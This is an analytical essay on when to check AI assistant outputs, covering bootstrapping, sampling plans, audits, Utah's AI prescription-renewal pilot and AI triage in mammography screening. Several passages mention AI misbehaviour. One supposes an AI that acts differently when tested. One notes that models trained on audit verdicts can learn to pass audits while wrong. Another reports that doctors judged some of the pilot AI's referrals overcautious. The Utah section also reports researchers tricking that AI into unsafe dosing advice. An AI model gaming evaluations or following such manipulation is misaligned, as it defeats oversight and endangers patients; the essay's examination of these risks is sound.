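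Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of all. A novice who can't judge an expert's current answer can sometimes judge past ones, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car runs after a repair.

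This kind of evidence works as well for a model as for a person, because it doesn't depend on motives, beliefs or style. But it works only where mistakes are eventually discovered. People find out within months that a sales forecast was bad, but they may never find out that a summary left out an important risk. An assistant could earn an excellent reputation for summaries only because nobody notices what is missing.

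### Asking the assistant whether it is right

Some ways of building a track record are worthless. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has no evidence that her fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then infers that the gauge was right. After repeating this for several days, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*. Stewart Cohen raised a closely related problem in 2002.

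An analyst could make the same mistake with an assistant:

1. The assistant gives a company's revenue as $4.2 billion.
2. The analyst believes it, and so believes that the revenue is $4.2 billion.
3. The assistant's answer matches what the analyst believes, so she counts it as correct.
4. She does the same for nine more companies and gets a score of ten out of ten.
5. She concludes that the assistant is reliable.

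Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" gives little evidence that an output is right. Suppose 10% of the figures it gives an analyst are wrong, and when asked to confirm them it stands by 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Of the figures it confirms, 9.5% are still wrong. If the analyst instead checks each figure against the company's filing, and accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 0.6% of the figures she accepts are wrong.

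Asking a source directly whether it is reliable has a similar weakness. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines a visitor to an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. The visitor asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes, so the answer doesn't distinguish between them. Half the fools also say yes, so if the three types are equally common, a yes raises the chance that the islander is a knight only from 33% to 40%.

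Philosophers agree more on the claim that bootstrapping fails than on why it fails. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) imagines testing his colour vision by looking at cards and judging their colours, which he has no other way of knowing. He knows before he starts that each judgment will seem to match the card, so the matches can't confirm that his vision is reliable. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* (Melchior, 2020) describes a common and similar diagnosis, that the method can only lead to the conclusion that a source is reliable, whether or not it is.

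Vogel's explanation is that nobody can use a method of forming beliefs to establish that method's reliability. Cohen objects that the mistake comes earlier, because if Roxanne really were entitled to believe that the gauge had been right every time, she would have good evidence that it was reliable. Barnett places the mistake at the start, arguing that people can't justifiably trust a source about anything unless they already have grounds to think it reliable. If he is right, the analyst already goes wrong when she accepts the first revenue figure, before she adds up the score.

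Barnett's principle may seem too strict, because people also can't confirm that their senses work without using them. Melchior answers by looking at what people find persuasive. Children believe what they see long before they can ask whether their eyesight is reliable, and later come to trust it through something like bootstrapping. But a source's own word doesn't convince someone who already doubts the source, and anyone deciding whether to check an assistant has already asked whether it is reliable.

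Roxanne can settle the matter with a dipstick, which measures the fuel without using the gauge. An outside check on the assistant must likewise be independent of it. The check must be able to indicate an error, and be more likely to do so when the assistant is wrong. The assistant can still help by supplying a page number or a quotation, but the analyst has to look in the filing herself, because the assistant could have invented the quotation too.

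Although getting the same answer twice confirms very little, asking the assistant again can expose an error, because if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

### When nobody can predict the errors

Once the gauge has matched the dipstick often enough, Roxanne can rely on the gauge alone. Glyph argues that users can never rely on an AI assistant this way and must check every result, because its mistakes are unpredictable and any result worth automating has consequences.

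Deciding whether to rely on an output requires knowing only the error rate and the stakes. Suppose a company has an assistant write 1,000 routine letters. Twenty contain a mistake, and each mistake takes half an hour to fix after the letter is sent. Checking takes three minutes per letter, so checking them all would take 50 hours and save at most 10. The company can therefore justify sending the letters unchecked, even though it can't tell which twenty are wrong. If each mistake took 50 hours to fix, checking every letter would be well worth the time.

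When a mistake takes half an hour to fix, the break-even error rate is at least 10%, and only 2% of these letters are wrong. If we can't tell in advance which outputs are more likely to be wrong, and the stakes are the same for each, unpredictability supports checking either all of them or none, apart from a sample checked to measure the error rate. Which is better depends on numbers that Glyph's argument leaves out.

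The argument becomes much stronger if the error rate itself is likely to change, and Glyph does say that the pattern of mistakes is constantly changing. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds every error, and an escaped error costs 300 minutes more than one the check finds. Checking is then worthwhile above an error rate of 1%. Past outputs show a rate of 0.5%, so the user stops checking. But if there is a 5% chance that the rate has since risen to 20%, the expected rate is

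$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 20\% \approx 1.5\%,$$

and the user should go on checking. A small chance of a large change can matter more than the measured rate.

The rate could change, for example, if the user gives the assistant a new kind of task, and it isn't always obvious when this has happened. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* cites a 2024 study in which changing only the format of a prompt altered a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Current models are probably much less sensitive to format, but people don't expect a colleague's accuracy to depend on the layout of a question at all.

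The vendor may also replace the model. Goldman argues that if experts have proved themselves and then train others, the trainees are probably competent too. A new model from a company whose earlier models did well deserves some trust for a similar reason. But it could be better on average and still be worse at the task a particular user cares about.

The most difficult possibility is that a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. If a fuel gauge read correctly only while the dipstick was in the tank, Roxanne could test it a thousand times and still run out of fuel. If an assistant can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind won't help. A better approach is to let it do ordinary work and decide afterwards which outputs to check, so that nothing in the task shows that a check is coming. Even this could fail if the system behaved badly only when the stakes were unusually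 high, because such cases are too rare to have a useful track record of their own.

These possibilities justify measuring the error rate repeatedly, including after any change of task or model. They justify checking every output only when the record is no guide, because the task is new, the system changes too fast or a single mistake would be disastrous. Many users are in that position because they lack a relevant record, not simply because they can't predict which answers are wrong. They include anyone who asks an assistant for a single important answer in a field where they have never tested it.

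### Having someone to answer for an output

Even an assistant that never made a mistake might leave work for a person. Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan may want to know the reasons, dispute them, and deal with a person who can change the decision. Some decisions also depend on values, such as how much risk a patient should accept for the chance of a longer life. There may be no right answer to use in measuring an error rate, but someone should still be able to explain and defend the choice.

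Institutions often meet this need by requiring a signature. One objection is that a signature from someone who doesn't understand the output adds no useful responsibility. Glyph describes a code reviewer who receives a feature too large to comprehend and eventually comes under pressure to approve it. If the feature succeeds, the programmer who prompted the AI gets a promotion. If it fails, people blame the reviewer who approved it for being careless, even though the reviewer had little chance of preventing the failure.

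This reply is less convincing if responsibility means paying for the harm. A company can promise to compensate anyone its assistant harms without having a person read each output, much as an employer can be liable for what its staff do. This promise gives the company a reason to measure the error rate and keep it low. Having someone sign each output adds little, especially if that person can't choose the assistant or measure how often it fails.

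Explaining a decision requires understanding it, but one person may not need to understand all of it. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. No single person could have done the whole experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Putting their names on it was still meaningful, because different members understood different parts and the team met to argue about the analysis. But when an assistant does part of the work, there may be nobody who understands that part, as with code that no one has read.

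A rule that a person must answer for every output is therefore worth having only if that person gets enough time to understand the output. Where people can appeal a decision and the organisation can reverse it, the organisation could save time by examining decisions only when someone objects. For example, a loan officer could study a refusal when the applicant appeals, provided the officer can find out why it happened and has the authority to overturn it. That wouldn't work for surgery, because the patient needs an explanation before agreeing to it.

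## Checking a sample of outputs

Factories had to choose between checking everything and checking nothing long before AI assistants existed. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for a company whose supplier delivers a stable share of defective parts. The company should compare that share with

$$\frac{\text{cost of inspecting one part}}{\text{cost of one defective part that gets through}}$$

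and inspect every part if the share is higher, or none if it is lower. For an assistant whose outputs take 5 minutes to check, and whose escaped errors cost 600 minutes each, the threshold is 5 ÷ 600, or 0.83%. Lijo's break-even rate for the same case is 0.85%, slightly higher because it allows for the time spent repairing errors.

When the error rate is known and stable, checking a sample never takes less time than the better of checking everything and checking nothing. If someone checks a share $f$ of the outputs and the error rate is $q$, checks and missed errors take an average of $5f + 600q(1-f)$ minutes per output. This changes linearly with $f$, so it is lowest when either everything or nothing is checked. At an error rate of 2%, checking everything takes 5 minutes per output, checking nothing takes 12, and checking one in ten takes 11.3. In acceptance sampling, a company judges a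 whole shipment by a sample. Deming called this a waste of money and, according to Michel Baudin's Blog (2017), blamed it for guaranteeing that "some customers will get defective products".

The rule has assumptions that offices often don't meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists some of them, including that the company tests every finished product and that a product with a defective part fails the test. So in Deming's factory someone eventually finds each defect, and the company learns how common defects are even if it never inspects a part on arrival. Nobody runs a final test on most letters and summaries. A company that stops checking them stops learning the error rate, so it won't notice if a new model or a new kind of task has changed that rate.

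### What a clean sample shows

Checking 5% of outputs at random catches only about 5% of the errors. The sample is useful mainly because it helps the company decide what to do with the other 95%.

Suppose someone checks $n$ outputs at random and finds no errors. If the error rate were $q$, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives roughly

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

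which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below this figure. The 2.1% limit given earlier for Lijo's 140 clean briefs comes from the same calculation. Showing that it is below Deming's threshold of 0.83% takes about 360 clean checks, or 30 hours of work.

Those 30 hours are 1,800 minutes, exactly three times the time lost to an escaped error. The ratio is always three because the threshold is the time a check takes divided by the time lost to an escaped error, and the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the threshold. A company that has been checking everything anyway needs no extra time to gather this evidence, as long as someone has kept count.

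The test is hard to pass. Under Deming's rule, an assistant with an error rate of 0.5% is good enough to go unchecked, but it would get through 360 checks without an error only about 16% of the time. An assistant with an error rate of 0.1% would pass about 70% of the time. If the checker finds one error, showing that the rate is below 0.83% takes a sample of about 570 outputs instead of 360.

A clean sample also doesn't mean there are no errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, 500 random checks find no errors about 8% of the time. If the company produces 10,000 outputs a year, about 50 are wrong, but a manager who reads "500 checked, no errors found" could easily believe that none are. A more accurate reading, from the rule of three, is that up to 0.6% of the outputs, or 60 a year, may be wrong.

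These figures assume that the checker finds every error in the sample, which earlier sections gave many reasons to doubt. If checkers catch only 70% of errors, 360 clean checks put the error rate below about 1.2%, not 0.83%. But because the sample is small, the company can check it more carefully. Even if it could never redo 10,000 briefs from scratch, it could have a second analyst redo a hundred without seeing the assistant's version.

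### Dodge's plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for switching between full checking and sampling as results come in. One version works like this:

1. Check every output until 100 in a row are correct.
2. Then check one in ten, chosen at random.
3. After finding an error, go back to checking every output.

Let $Q = (1-q)^{100}$, the chance that 100 outputs in a row are correct. A spell of full checking lasts $(1-Q)/(qQ)$ outputs on average. A spell of sampling lasts $10/q$, because the chance that an output is both wrong and checked is $q/10$. Dividing the number of checks in the two spells by the number of outputs gives the share checked in the long run:

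$$F = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,Q}.$$

At an error rate of 0.5%, full checking lasts about 130 outputs and sampling about 2,000, so the plan checks about 15% of outputs. At 5%, full checking lasts about 3,360 outputs and sampling 200, so the plan checks about 95%. The table also shows the average time per output, again counting 5 minutes for each check and 600 for each escaped error.

| Error rate | Share checked | Outputs that go out wrong | Minutes: no checks | Minutes: full checks | Minutes: Dodge's plan |
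|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 0.6 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% | 3 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 12 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 30 | 5 | 6.3 |

In every row, either no checks or full checks would take less time than Dodge's plan, as expected from Deming's rule. The plan is worthwhile when nobody knows which row applies. Suppose an assistant spends half its time at an error rate of 0.1% and half at 5%, in long, unpredictable spells. The average time lost per output is 15.3 minutes with no checks, 5 minutes with full checks, and about 3.7 minutes with Dodge's plan.

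The plan does worst at error rates near 2%, where errors are common enough to waste a lot of time but runs of 100 correct outputs still happen often enough to end full checking too soon. Requiring 360 correct outputs in a row, the number given by the rule of three, reduces the time lost at a 2% error rate from 8.8 minutes to 5.0 and increases it at 0.5% only from 3.3 to 3.8.

Under the 100-output version, no more than about 1.1% of outputs go out wrong in the long run, whatever the assistant's error rate. This guarantee is the plan's main attraction for a manufacturer, but it requires that the error rate is constant, that errors occur independently, and that checkers catch and fix every error in the outputs they check. Statisticians later designed plans whose limit holds even when the error rate fluctuates. Imperfect checks are harder to deal with. If the error rate is 5% and checkers miss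 30% of errors, they return to sampling too easily, so the share of outputs checked falls from 95% to 80% and 2.2% of outputs go out wrong instead of 0.25%.

Sampling also takes time to reveal a change in the error rate. If the rate jumps to 5% while the company is checking one output in ten, the assistant will produce about 200 outputs before a checker finds the first error, and by then nine other errors will have gone undetected.

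### Audits that deter

Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, partly because the possibility of an audit deters cheating on the rest. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a person deciding whether to break a rule weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An employee who faces a 5% chance of an audit has no reason to add $100 to an expense claim if getting caught would cost more than $2,000.

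In 1979 another economist, Robert Townsend, analysed contracts between investors and a business owner whose profits the investors can see only by paying for an audit. Under the best contract in the basic version of his model, the investors audit whenever the owner reports too little profit to pay them in full. The owner therefore always tells the truth, and the audits never uncover a lie. If the investors stopped auditing because of this, the owner would start lying. A clean record can justify fewer audits if they only measure errors, but not if they also prevent them.

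Very little of this applies to a model, because most of its errors aren't deliberate. Telling it that someone may audit the output might change what it writes, but only a test could show whether the change is an improvement. Developers can also use audit results to train the next version, which is closer to correction than to deterrence. But if auditors keep missing one kind of error, training on their verdicts can teach the model to produce outputs that pass the audit even when they are wrong.

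Deterrence works better on the person who uses the assistant. In an earlier example, a worker passed on outputs unread because an error that got through lost the organisation 600 minutes but the worker only 60. If the organisation audits one output in ten after the worker hands it over, a penalty worth 5,400 minutes for each error found would make the worker's expected loss equal to the organisation's. But that is more than two weeks' pay, and a careful colleague who checked but missed an error would face it too. A smaller penalty for skipping the check would be fairer, if auditors can tell who skipped it.

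An audit programme designed to catch wrongdoers usually gives a poor estimate of the error rate, because auditors look where they expect to find problems. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most audits by how suspicious a return looks, and it has run a separate programme of random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. A company that checks only the outputs its staff complain about also needs random checks to estimate how often the assistant is wrong.

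### Legal document review

Lawyers in large US lawsuits have used random samples to validate software for more than a decade. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, sometimes from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people read only those near the top. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, the lawyers then read a random sample of the rest, a procedure called an elusion test.

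Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents, and 15 out of a random sample of 1,500 turn out to be relevant. That rate of 1% suggests that the software discarded about 9,000 relevant documents. If people found 36,000 relevant documents among those they read, the review found about 80% of the total. If they found only 9,000, it missed about half. A low error rate among discarded documents is therefore not enough to show that the review worked. The estimates are also quite uncertain, and in the first case the true share found could be anywhere from about 71% to 88%.

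In a 2018 order in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens, a federal court in Chicago set out a stricter test. Under it, an expert reads a sample of 3,000 documents, 2,000 of which the software had excluded, without knowing how the software or earlier reviewers had classified each one. This makes the check more independent and also measures the mistakes of the people who read the other documents.

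Sampling works well here because the law requires only a reasonable search, and missing one relevant document among thousands rarely does serious harm. The errors are also common enough for a sample of a few thousand documents to include some.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The plan for a pilot in Utah includes sampling, in a setting where errors could hurt someone. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a patient picks a drug from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

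The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement resembles Dodge's plan but has no rule for returning to full review after an error. It lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set required levels for them.

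Sources differ on the size of the first phase. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to reach 250 in all nine classes to leave the first phase. The signed agreement gives the figure as 250 patients in total, as does Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The state can amend the agreement in writing, so the larger figure may reflect a later decision.

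If doctors reviewed 250 renewals in each class and found no errors, the error rate in every class would probably be below 1.2%. If they spread 250 reviews evenly over nine classes, each class would get about 28, and the error rate in any one of them could still be about 10% even if they found no errors. This difference matters a great deal because the list includes not only antihistamines and vitamins but also blood thinners, where a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed or a stroke.

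The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

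Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a higher figure of 97% counts the cases in which either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. Reviewing the approvals again might have lowered it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but doctors who agree can all be missing the same fact.

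The reviewers could easily miss a fact that the AI missed, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new kidney problem, a doctor reading the same record might not find out about it either. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no public sign that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. A better audit would take a small random sample of patients and have a doctor examine them, or at least read their full medical records. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians.

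Nonalgorithmic reports that by the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If reviewers looked at about 600 renewals, those 13 are roughly 2%, with a plausible range of 1% to 4%. Few of these cases may have been dangerous. An earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements reported in the first months between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" and mentioned no serious incidents.

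After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the sampling had not begun. At the pace of the first nine months, reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals would mean three to seven checks a month. If 2% of renewals were unsafe, five checks in a month would find none of them about 90% of the time, and collecting 360 checks would take between four and a half and nine years. More patients would probably use a faster service, which would increase the number of checks. But a minimum of, say, 100 checks a month would be a better rule, because how much a sample can show depends on the number of checks rather than the percentage of renewals reviewed.

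In April 2026 eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) gives the reason that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objects to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time.

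If the board means that only a full reassessment is ever safe, its argument also counts against many ordinary renewals. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Patients who can't get an appointment may also stop taking a drug they need. A fair comparison would measure how often ordinary renewals are unsafe or late, but the pilot has no comparison group to show this. The state acknowledged on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

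### Rare and catastrophic errors

Sampling suits errors that are frequent enough to find and mild enough to tolerate while someone looks for them. Suppose an escaped error is catastrophic and loses 600,000 minutes instead of 600, while a check still takes 5. Deming's threshold falls to one error in 120,000 outputs, and showing that an assistant is below it takes 360,000 checks that find no errors. Those checks take 30,000 hours, which is still as much time as three escaped errors would lose.

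A sample is also unlikely to catch such an error directly. If one of 120,000 outputs is catastrophic, checking a random tenth of them takes 1,000 hours and has a 90% chance of missing it. When the check comes after the output is in use, as it would in Utah's later phases, it may find the error too late to protect the patient.

Some dangerous failures hardly ever appear in ordinary use. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. A random sample of patients renewing their blood pressure tablets would probably never include such an attack, so people have to look for these failures deliberately. The state responded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely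 and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. A hard stop applies to every request, so it can block a very rare case that a monthly sample would almost certainly miss, but only if someone anticipated that case.

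## Sending only risky outputs to a person

Triage scores each output by how likely it is to be wrong or how much harm it could do. Outputs that score above a threshold go to a person, and the rest get a lighter check or none. This focuses attention on the most likely or most harmful mistakes, whereas random sampling gives every output the same chance of being checked.

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and the score flags 200 outputs, including 40 of the wrong ones. That leaves 10 errors among the 800 unflagged outputs, an error rate of 1.25%, compared with 20% among the flagged ones. A check takes 5 minutes and finds every error. If each escaped error loses the company 600 minutes, Deming's threshold is 0.83%, so the unflagged outputs are worth checking too. At 300 minutes per escaped error, the threshold rises to 1.67%, and the company should leave them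 unchecked.

| Total minutes for 1,000 outputs | Escaped error costs 300 | Escaped error costs 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Check everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Check only the flagged outputs | 4,000 | 7,000 |

With this score, checking only the flagged outputs is the best of the three policies when an escaped error causes a loss of 25 to 400 minutes. A better score widens the range. If the 200 flagged outputs included 45 of the errors, the upper limit would double to 800 minutes.

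The unflagged outputs could also get a quicker check. If a one-minute check finds half of their errors, the total in the 600-minute case is 4,800 minutes, slightly less than the total for checking everything fully. Reviewers should do better on the flagged outputs than on a mixed pile, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

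The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

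| | Two readers for all | AI triage |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, nearly all because fewer examinations were read twice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which cuts the average from 2 readings per woman to 1.1.

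Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant. Radiologists in the AI group found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. No group had the AI's marks without the triage, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of the marks. The marks probably explain the increase, though, because removing a second reader is unlikely to help radiologists find more cancers.

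A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial supports reserving the second check for the cases that need it most, but it doesn't show that removing the first check is safe.

### Leaving low-risk images unread

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. In a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested whether radiologists could skip the images least likely to show cancer. The researchers applied two strategies to the same women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, examinations that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without being read, and two radiologists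 read the rest with AI support.

The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer. It also found more cancers, 228 compared with 198 in the standard reading. But OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 24 cancers turned up only in the standard reading, and that 11 of these were in images the AI strategy left unread.

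If the workload fell because about 64% of examinations went unread, reading all those examinations twice would take some 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. The standard strategy as a whole needed about 320 readings per cancer. Radiologists' time therefore finds many more cancers when spent on other examinations, though that doesn't help the 11 women with these cancers.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers a larger sample, from Norway. The 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores contained only 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%). Twelve of those 107 had looked suspicious to both radiologists, so the AI's misses weren't all subtle. The same group contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%), which were diagnosed after two radiologists had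 read the images and cleared the women. The AI and the radiologists therefore often missed the same cancers, and leaving the images unread wouldn't have changed the outcome of screening for these 625.

In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists still read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, and they could see the tag. Among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women for further tests and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. The system also warned radiologists when they had cleared an examination that it had rated highly suspicious. Those warnings led to 541 recalls, which found 204 cancers, about one for every 2.7 recalls. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at images tagged as normal, so there could have been more than 20 cancers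 in that group.

In all three studies, radiologists read the images that the AI would have excluded. This makes it possible to count the cancers they found in those images, but not to learn what happens to women over several rounds of screening if nobody reads their images.

### When to automate and what to disclose

When triage sends a case to a person, someone must also decide whether that person should see the AI's opinion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

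The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates toward the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists could add something useful.

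Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. That mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit. But they also treated the predictions as evidence independent of their own judgment, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

For example, suppose half of similar patients have a disease, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 60%. If both rely on exactly the same evidence, the chance is still 60%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and gets 69%. This mistake can mislead even someone who generally trusts the AI too little, so the finding is compatible with the automation bias described earlier.

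The study concludes that most cases should go to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial, according to RSNA (2025). The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a newer one might strengthen the case for automation, though better training for radiologists could also make working together more worthwhile.

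Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a general way to choose between automating a case and leaving it to a person. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing $x$. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, it is right with probability $x$ when it answers "true" and $1-x$ when it answers "false". It should decide alone whenever

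$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x).$$

To estimate $V$, the researchers had 1,501 people online judge 30 factual statements each, with probabilities from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment helped considerably. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it certain to be true than when it gave 50%.

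The researchers then predicted how accurate different policies would be:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

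A second experiment tested all of these except full automation, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's probability adds about six points when they decide every case, but almost nothing once the AI handles the cases it is confident about. This is because people then receive only the uncertain cases, so they don't learn much from being told that the AI is uncertain.

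The paper estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, the best policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate is for untrained people checking statements drawn from Wikipedia, and it counts every mistake equally. An expert checking for rare but serious errors could still help a lot.

### What the score must deliver

The rule for automation works only if the AI's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often it is right. Of 100 outputs that a calibrated assistant rates 90% likely to be correct, about 90 are correct. An assistant that gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

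A confidence score also has to rank right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

An assistant that is right 95% of the time and rates every output at 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help anyone choose which outputs to check. Another score might rank outputs well but have the wrong numbers, so it can't be used on its own to set the threshold. The wrong numbers are easier to fix, because a company with records of past outputs can look up how often those with a given score were wrong.

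*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found that a model ranked problems reasonably well by how likely it was to solve them, but its estimates were terribly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate the chance for each. On the 87 problems suitable for the test, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved about 5% of the problems it had rated below 70%, and three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%. The AUROC of its estimates was 71%.

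With only nine successes, that ranking could be much better than chance or barely better. Letting the model choose problems it was confident about also probably made it look more overconfident than it is, since it would tend to choose problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Predicting whether one can solve a problem is also different from judging a finished answer.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested finished answers. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between that probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence therefore scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and lower is better.

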